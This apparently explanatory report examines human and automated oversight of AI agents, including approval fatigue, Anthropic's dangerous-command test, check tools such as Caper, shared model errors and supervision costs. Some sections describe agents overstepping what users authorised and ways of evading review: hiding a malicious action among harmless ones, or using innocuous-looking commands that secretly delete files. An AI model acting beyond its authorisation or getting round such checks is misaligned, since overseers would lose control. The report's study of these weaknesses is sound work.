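Anthropic looked beyond its own coding product by examining 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public developer interface. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending an email. About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These findings broadly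 agree with *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 interviews. Anthropic summarises that paper as showing that agents in real use tend to be simple and supervised by people.

The 0.8% is less reassuring than it looks, because it amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample and counts every call equally, however much is at stake. If the invoice agent makes 20 calls to read documents and one to pay, fewer than 5% of its calls are irreversible, even though every invoice ends in a payment.

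The figures also cover only one developer's models between late 2025 and early 2026, and software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. Anthropic used Claude for the classification and found in manual checks that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later, or always tell real actions from tests.

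### Do experienced users supervise less?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how users supervise rather than a decline in supervision. On this reading, new users approve each action and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions is evidence for this, but people interrupt for many reasons. If experienced users' reasons match the overall figures, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in only about three in 100 turns. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving everything. We also can't tell from an uninterrupted turn whether anybody was watching.

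For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 people who used coding agents for professional work. The interviewees rarely monitored the agents live, and most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning as it worked. When they did spot trouble, it was often through indirect signs such as an unusually long run. Some found that correcting an agent midway worked badly, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

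The 17 developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues supervised their AI agents mostly before and after the work. They restricted what the agent could do, planned with it, broke large tasks into small ones and reviewed the results. Their effort varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The researchers suspect that live monitoring was rare because these developers gave their agents small, quick tasks. The sample is small, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

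Together, the two sources support fairly well the claim that experienced users supervise agents differently from new users, though with less live monitoring than Anthropic suggests. The claim that they don't supervise less is still unproven, and to test it researchers would need to compare how many errors new and experienced users let through on similar tasks. The result might not apply to invoices, because a developer can run a program to see whether it works, while a clerk checking an invoice has to find the delivery note.

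In August 2026 Anthropic replaced approval for each action with an automated check as the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The check blocks actions it classifies as risky, and the agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This is close to exception review, with software selecting most of the exceptions.

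### Sending uncertain cases to people

Exception review works well if people are given the cases they handle better than the AI does. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for finding these cases and tests it on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, gave a probability that each statement was true.

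If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" whenever *x* is above 0.5. Its chance of being right is then *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers measured *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classified correctly when they saw the AI's probability. A person should decide the case when

*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

At *x* = 0.5 the AI can only guess, so it is right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. But when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than they would have by copying the AI. They trusted their own judgement too much. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement at *x* = 1 than at *x* = 0.5.

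Agarwal and colleagues used the first group's results to design several arrangements, then tried them on new participants:

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

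Dividing the cases beat giving them all to either side. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

The advantage shrinks as AI improves. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web and on its own was right 86.4% of the time. They calculated that people should still decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but that this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over full automation. They did not run a new experiment, and assumed that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's.

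Fact-checking also differs from paying invoices because every fact-checking mistake counted the same, while a mistake on a larger invoice can lose more money. If an agent is 95% sure of a payment, the expected loss is at most $2 on a $40 invoice and $4,000 on an $80,000 one. The company should send the larger invoice to a person even though the agent is equally confident about both.

### When the agent is confidently wrong

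The method depends on calibrated probabilities. An AI system is calibrated if about 90% of the predictions to which it gives a 90% chance turn out to be right. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o by comparing its raw scores with the correct answers in a database of almost 42,000 statements. Few companies have a similar database for their agents.

Without such a correction, an agent's confidence can be badly misleading. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents on long, specialised tasks also overestimated their results on average.

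*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to errors compounding over many steps and to the uncertainty that outside tools add. If the invoice agent has to get five independent steps right and is 95% reliable at each, it processes only 77% of invoices correctly, so its confidence in the last step is a poor guide to whether it processed the whole invoice correctly.

Even a well-calibrated agent makes some confident errors. In the earlier example, the agent paid 900 invoices without asking and got 15 wrong, an error rate of 1.7%. An agent that reported 98% confidence in those payments would have been about as accurate as it reported, and the company would still have overpaid for the gloves. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, in general, the cases where a person or an AI system has the advantage cannot be identified from their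 predictions alone, even when those predictions are calibrated. To identify those cases, someone has to compare the predictions with what actually happened.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives a procedure for this. Experts evaluate a set of the agent's answers, and the organisation uses their verdicts to decide which answers to release and which to escalate, while controlling the error rate among those it releases. The invoice company can more simply audit a random sample of the payments the agent made without asking. A sample of 50 of the 900 would have a 42% chance of missing all 15 errors. Checking 200 would take the clerk ten hours and reduce that chance to about 2%.

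## Whether human review catches agents' errors

Checking 200 payments gives the clerk a good chance of finding an error only if she recognises a bad payment when she sees one. All human review of agents' work depends on reviewers recognising the errors they see, and recent experiments suggest that they often don't.

### What a review needs

A review stops an error only if the reviewer can see the error, has the skill and time to recognise it, wants to find it, and can stop the action. If each of these four conditions holds for 80% of errors, independently of the others, review stops only 41% of them.

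A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary cannot catch an error that the summary repeats, as with the misread glove delivery. Even if the clerk has the delivery note, she has to decipher the warehouse's handwriting, and she has a reason not to try if her manager judges her on speed.

A reviewer may lack the power to stop an action even when the company appears to have provided it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action, from a gate, which blocks it. For example, if a clerk marks a payment "rejected" in a spreadsheet but the bank releases every scheduled payment at 5 p.m., the payment still goes out.

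### Bainbridge's ironies

People learn to recognise errors by doing the work, and automation takes that work away. Bainbridge made this argument about the operators of industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But manual skills deteriorate without practice, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. Failures also tend to require unusual actions, so operators need more skill than usual when they are out of practice.

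Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. The invoice company could face this problem too. A clerk who has matched invoices by hand for ten years knows which suppliers bill for freight separately, but someone who has only approved the agent's payments has had little chance to learn this.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

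She also called a monitor's job "impossible" when a company uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for the decision. The monitor then has no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. Her point applies only partly to invoices, since the clerk can read a delivery note at least as well as the agent can. It applies more when the reviewer could not have done the agent's work.

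Bainbridge based the argument in her short paper on research on industrial control, so it doesn't show how often people miss AI agents' errors. The clerk's situation also differs from that of an operator watching a quiet display, because the agent keeps asking her to decide and the right answer is nearly always yes.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe it as the start of a longer process in which "oversight degrades the overseer". Routine requests encourage quick, habitual decisions, and people find it hard to switch back to careful reasoning in the middle of a task. Over months, reviewers get less practice at looking for evidence and doubting what they see, and they become worse at reviewing.

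The agent may then get worse as well, because developers often use people's approvals to evaluate or train their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends it. This makes the next reviewer's job harder.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Several sources describe fatigue within a session, and an experiment has now studied it. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other kinds of automation, early studies of AI-assisted writing and self-reports. The training loop is a plausible hypothesis. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. This difference makes reviewing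 agents harder to learn, but not necessarily impossible.

If reviewers do tire, asking them to approve more can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action among the first *C* requests and then becomes less reliable with each further one:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of requests so far. If *C* is 50, the reviewer catches everything up to the 50th request, 60% of dangerous actions at the 70th, and 20% from the 90th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of them labelled by him as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. When all 125 went to the reviewer, 39% of the dangerous actions got through. That share fell to 22% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 72% of actions, even though some dangerous actions then went ahead unreviewed.

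Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows only what would happen if people tired in this way. It also suggests how an attacker could exploit that fatigue. With *C* at 25 and a cautious system that sent 88% of routine actions to a human for review, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of getting it approved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate real attacks of this kind.

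### A test with 1,053 people

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to perform a single action, but a much smaller share of its plans. Most requests are harmless, so it is impossible to tell from the approval rate whether people read them. To find out, Anthropic had to show people a request they should refuse.

The company published the study in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

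The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check's performance did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused six that the check allowed. The other two figures in this table follow from the totals:

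| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring permission from both the person and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the check alone. People caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

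Fatigue only partly explains the poor result, because even early in a session people missed about five in six dangerous commands. Many may never have read the requests closely.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it was about to make. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. They may have guessed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. A developer connected to a company's live database would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

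The 89% is also not enough to judge the check, because a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test on 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. Still, higher stakes would have to make people more than six times as good at catching dangerous commands for them to match the check. It seems safe to conclude that people who click through long series of requests miss most of the dangerous ones, but not that careful reviewers catch only 13.6%.

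Anthropic also studied real use in May and June 2026, where people had something at stake. An AI model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

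This comparison is more realistic than the experiment but less controlled. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session differently. They are consistent with the experiment's result but don't confirm the size of the effect.

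### Showing the reviewer more

A permission request gives a person little information, so a fuller record of the agent's work might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research that tested this. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

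In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could correct it along the way. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Results were better on simpler tasks. Only one of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, when a participant believed a log that listed three added items although the basket contained only two.

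For the second study, the researchers prepared three summaries of finished work by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a written explanation with links to the evidence. The third, a specification, listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants then judged whether the agent's answers were right:

| Display | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time per answer |
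|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow but hides mistakes within a step.

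The third study compared the original display with a new one that combined the specification with the full record. Participants made 48 judgements with each display and got 35 right with the original and 37 with the new one, which is not a meaningful improvement. With the new display, they took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify an error, down from 271. But they were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6.

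These estimates are rough because they come from only 12 people. They still give some support to Mitchell and colleagues, who accept that better tools are necessary but warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust. In the gloves example, a green tick beside "quantities match" could easily make the clerk more confident in a wrong payment. A note that the agent had read the quantity from handwriting would give her a reason to open the document.

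The participants also had an easier job than most reviewers. They knew their task was to judge each answer, and at least half the answers in the second and third studies were wrong. Only 4% of the invoice agent's payments are wrong, and the clerk has other work to do.

### Doctors and teachers

Experiments in medicine have found similar problems. Researchers there often study automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

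*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Expertise helped a lot but did not solve the problem. However, the AI product was fictional, and radiologists might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often.

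People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is bad for oversight because companies are most likely to want AI's help with work that is hard to check.

But human review can catch errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI system. General cardiologists judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported details. Cardiologists overseeing the system identified most of these, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. In another randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers found no signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes, but this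 doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in an AI system's scores for teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored the videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores, with a warning that the AI could be wrong, and rated how far they agreed with each. The analysis compared 26 planted errors with 80 sound scores. Given a planted error and a sound score picked at random, the participants would agree less with the planted error 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the AI's scores also made the participants' own scores more accurate on average.

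These experts had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They had already formed an opinion, they knew to expect mistakes, and the mistakes were common. The studies differ in too many ways to show which advantage mattered most, but a company can easily give its own reviewers the first one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. For example, the invoice clerk could type in the quantity on the delivery note before the screen shows what the agent read.

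They also recommend planting known errors in the reviewer's work and treating missed ones as a sign that she needs a break, a change of task or more training. Suppose the company adds 20 false invoices to the clerk's queue, with safeguards so that none can be paid, and she catches 15. Her true detection rate is probably between about 50% and 90%. This range is wide, but most companies have no estimate at all. Bainbridge cautioned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. The company could limit this loss of trust by planting few errors and telling the clerk afterwards which they were.

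### The case for automated checking

An automated check can examine every action without getting tired. It may also do well at work that requires expertise. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI system reviewed papers submitted to AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and organisers preferred its reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But people can prefer a review that misses errors, and this system misread some equations and tables.

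Anthropic's check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Anthropic's agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the cases it missed, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a request to tidy up some work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

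Outside researchers have found a more serious weakness. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares automated checks on two sets of coding tasks. The first, SABER, contains ordinary requests that can lead to harm. In the second, a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. Each task in the second set has a safe version, with the same command but a harmless tool, to measure how often a check blocks good work. The researchers also built their own check, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the system and looks at what changed before deciding whether to keep the result.

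| Check | Harmful outcomes on SABER | Harmful outcomes with hidden harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode reduced harm only slightly in this test. The researchers used other developers' models for both the agent and the check, so the result does not measure the product as Anthropic ships it. But it helps explain why the 89% may not carry over to other dangers. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous from their text. In this test, dangerous and safe commands looked the same, so a check that reads only their text could not tell them apart. When Wu and colleagues removed Caper's report of what had changed, Caper blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

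An automated check, like a human reviewer, therefore needs to see the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) similarly found that an AI judge did damage when it could not see the constraints the work had to meet. A second AI system that reads only the invoice agent's summary will approve the payment for the gloves.

Making a check stricter can also produce more false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI system looking for defects in code caught 33 of 110. When it was also told to look for whatever the existing tests did not cover, it caught 67, but its false-alarm rate rose by about 21 percentage points. If those alarms go to a person, they add to the many requests that made human review unreliable.

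### Shared blind spots

Even if the second AI system opens the delivery note, it may also read the 10 as 100 when it runs on the same model as the agent. Different models tend to make the same mistakes too, so using several may not solve the problem.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the nine models were worth:

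effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models give nine votes if their errors are unrelated (*φ* = 0), but only one if their errors are identical (*φ* = 1). The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would give fewer than 2.6 votes.

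The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Shared errors are also hard to discover because models that are consistently wrong together produce no disagreement to investigate, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

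In most of this research, several models answer the same question about the same material. A check can do better if it addresses a different question or uses different evidence. Anthropic's agent and the check on it both run on Claude models, yet the check stopped 83% of the 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The agent's task was to finish the work, while the check's was to assess whether the user had authorised the action. Caper did better than the other checks because it had evidence they lacked.

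On Kohli's measure, human annotators' judgements of the same sentence pairs counted as 5.79 independent votes, far more than the models' did. But independence helps little if the reviewer is inattentive, and Anthropic's testers caught only six of the 116 commands that its check missed.

A simple rule can catch some errors without another model or a more attentive clerk. If warehouse staff counted the gloves on arrival and entered the number directly into the accounts, a rule that compares this count with the invoice would hold the $900 payment, regardless of how the agent read the delivery note.

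## What oversight costs and how many agents one person can supervise

A rule that compares the warehouse's count with the invoice takes none of the clerk's time as long as it works. But someone in the warehouse has to count the gloves and enter the number, and someone has to fix the rule when a supplier starts billing by the pair instead of the box. A company that budgets only for the clerk's checking will miss these costs.

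### Costs at each stage

Overseeing an agent involves at least six kinds of work, which fall at different times:

| When | Cost | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Specifying the task and its limits | The manager writes the agent's role and revises it when a new kind of case turns up |
| During the work | Waiting and switching | An invoice waits while the clerk finishes a phone call, and she then needs a minute to work out what the agent is asking |
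| During the work or soon after | Checking | The clerk compares the invoice with the order and delivery record |
| After an error | Repairing | The clerk recovers an overpayment and looks for others like it |
| Throughout | Keeping records | The company stores the evidence for each payment and controls who can read it |
| When somebody objects | Handling disputes | The clerk explains to a supplier why its payment was short |

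Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that lighter supervision moves the work of oversight to other stages instead of removing it. They call this the reduced-supervision paradox. If nobody watches each step, somebody must decide beforehand how far the agent's authority extends and which actions need confirmation. The system must record enough for a person to notice trouble and step in. Afterwards, somebody must validate the result and repair any damage. If an affected person complains, the organisation needs evidence and a way to hear the complaint.

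Shi and DiFranzo did not measure how many hours any of this takes, but the invoice company can serve as an example. As before, approving every payment catches 30 of the agent's 40 errors, and exception review catches 25. Suppose each error the clerk catches takes 12 minutes to process by hand, each error that escapes takes an hour to fix once somebody notices it, and one in five escaped errors also leads to a two-hour dispute. The figures for specifying, switching and records are guesses.

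| Hours per 1,000 invoices | Approving every payment | Exception review |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 3 | 8 |
| Waiting and switching | 2 | 5 |
| Checking | 50 | 5 |
| Repairing | 16 | 20 |
| Keeping records | 2 | 4 |
| Handling disputes | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 77 | 48 |

Exception review saves 45 hours of checking but adds 16 hours at other stages, so it saves 29 hours of staff time overall. It also lets five more bad payments through, and the table leaves out any money the company never recovers. The 16 added hours may fall on people other than the clerk. If the manager writes the rules and a colleague handles the disputes, the clerk's timesheet will overstate the saving.

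An agent's mistakes can be hard to repair. Shi and DiFranzo point out that retrying a failed task does not undo its effects outside the system and may make them worse. If an agent has paid a supplier twice, running the payment again would add a third payment. A software team that restores an overwritten file from a saved copy still cannot unsend the emails that went out in the meantime, and a customer whose agent bought the wrong nonrefundable ticket needs compensation.

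Besides the cost of storage, keeping a full log can expose private data to people who have no need for it. Readers also need different things from the log. An auditor may want the permissions in force at the time, while a supplier needs only an account of its own payment and a way to have mistakes corrected.

Organisations can find much less public information about how to check agents' actions and deal with their mistakes than about what agents can do. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents on agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 40 clearly described the agent's tools and 37 its activity records. Only six made clear where a check would come before a consequential action, two how to recover from a bad action, and one how an affected person could challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, one person did most of the coding, and the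 systems may have safeguards that their makers did not describe. Still, a company that relies on such documents will find it easier to estimate an agent's abilities than the cost of undoing its mistakes.

### Timing whole tasks

Researchers can measure several of these costs together by timing tasks with and without AI. The time with AI includes writing instructions, waiting, checking and fixing, but this method misses errors that surface months later.

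METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials of AI use with experienced open-source programmers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 of their own tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

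The 19% slowdown describes tools that are now well out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI appeared to save time, but neither estimate rules out no effect:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Members of that group who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
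| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off.

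Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, so they found it hard to report how long each task took. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for people who used several agents at once. A company trying to estimate the cost of oversight can face the same problem. If a clerk answers one agent's question while a second works and a third waits, the company has no obvious way to divide her hour among them.

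### What workers report

Surveys avoid some of these difficulties but depend on people's memory and judgement. METR (2026), which surveyed people about AI's effects on speed and value, cautioned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In METR's first trial, for example, developers were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

The most detailed recent figures come from the Work AI Index 2026. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Botsitting, botshitting, and the hidden human labor of AI at work*, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Workers said that automation by AI saved them about 11 hours a week. They also reported spending 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which the researchers call "botsitting":

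| Activity | Hours per week | Kind of oversight cost |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 | Specifying |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 | Checking |
| Debugging | 1.7 | Repairing |
| Other, such as cleaning up and moving between tools | 0.2 | Repairing and switching |

It is unclear whether workers had already subtracted the 6.4 hours of botsitting when they estimated that AI saves them 11 hours. Hinds and colleagues write as though they had not, which would leave a saving of 4.6 hours. But a worker who says that AI saves her two hours on a report may have already allowed for the time she spent correcting it. If workers estimated this way, the full 11 hours are a gain. Workers also spent 27% of their AI time, or about 4.7 hours a week, learning the tools and building agents. If their estimates left out both this time and the botsitting, nothing remains of the saving, although some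 of the learning should save time later.

The Work AI Institute, which published the index, also has a conflict of interest. Its sponsor is the AI company Glean, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*. Glean sells a tool for searching a company's internal information, and the largest item in the table is the time workers spend supplying context that their AI tools lack. This doesn't make the figure wrong, but Glean benefits if readers conclude that missing context is the main problem.

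The survey covers AI tools generally, so a company shouldn't treat 6.4 hours as the cost of supervising agents. It also shouldn't try to cut that time to zero. Workers who said AI improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported the least benefit. 41% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they could not explain. They save time on checking, but a colleague may later have to check the work with less idea of what it was supposed to achieve.

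### The strain of supervising

The hours also don't measure how tiring the work is. The consulting firm BCG surveyed 1,488 US workers for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI had experienced this mental fatigue, and that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

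According to a summary by Particle.news, workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did less of it. Those with "brain fry" reported 39% more major errors, and 34% of them wanted to leave their jobs, compared with 25% of the others. If fatigue causes the errors, giving a clerk too many agents to supervise adds to the work of fixing them as well as wearing her out.

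The survey can't establish that supervising AI causes fatigue. People with demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and feel more tired, and someone who is already exhausted may remember more mistakes. Workers felt more productive as they went from one AI tool to three, and less productive beyond that. This doesn't show that a person can manage three agents, because a tool that sits unused most of the day needs much less attention than an agent that asks a question every ten minutes.

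### Calculating the span of supervision

The number of agents one person can oversee at once is the span of supervision. Researchers who study people controlling several robots estimate it with a formula they call fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work usefully without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to check on it and get it going again. While one agent runs, the person can attend to others, so the number of agents one person can supervise is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus 1 for the agent already running.

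If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, the fan-out is 20 / 4 + 1 = 6. If it needs ten minutes of attention, the fan-out is 3. In the first case, each agent needs attention every 24 minutes, and six four-minute interactions fill that time, leaving the person none for email, a break or an unusually hard case.

Interaction time should include the time the person takes to remember what the agent was doing. If this raises interaction time from four minutes to six, the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3, so the person can handle only four agents.

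Agents that run for longer do not automatically let one person supervise more of them. Anthropic reports that the longest turns in Claude Code, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. But an agent that works for twice as long may produce twice as much to check. If neglect time rises from 20 to 40 minutes and interaction time from four to eight, the fan-out is still 6. The person can oversee more agents only if checking time grows more slowly than the agent's output, which may happen when a test can establish whether the result is right.

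The formula assumes that an agent stops until somebody attends to it. An invoice agent that sets doubtful invoices aside and carries on with the next one never stops, so the number of agents the clerk can supervise depends on how much checking each one creates per hour. Under exception review, an agent that processes 50 invoices an hour holds five of them, which take 15 minutes to check, so she could keep up with four agents if she did nothing else. If she had to approve every payment, a single agent would create 150 minutes of checking each hour. Keeping up with it would take two and a half clerks, and with only one clerk the agent would spend much of its time waiting.

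### When several agents need attention at once

Fan-out also assumes that the agents take turns. In practice, two may stop at the same moment, and one of them then has to wait. A standard queueing model can estimate the effect. Suppose the agents stop at random times, and their running and interaction times vary widely around averages of 20 and four minutes. One person answers their requests in order:

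| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for attention | Average number of agents running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 1.5 minutes | 2.4 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
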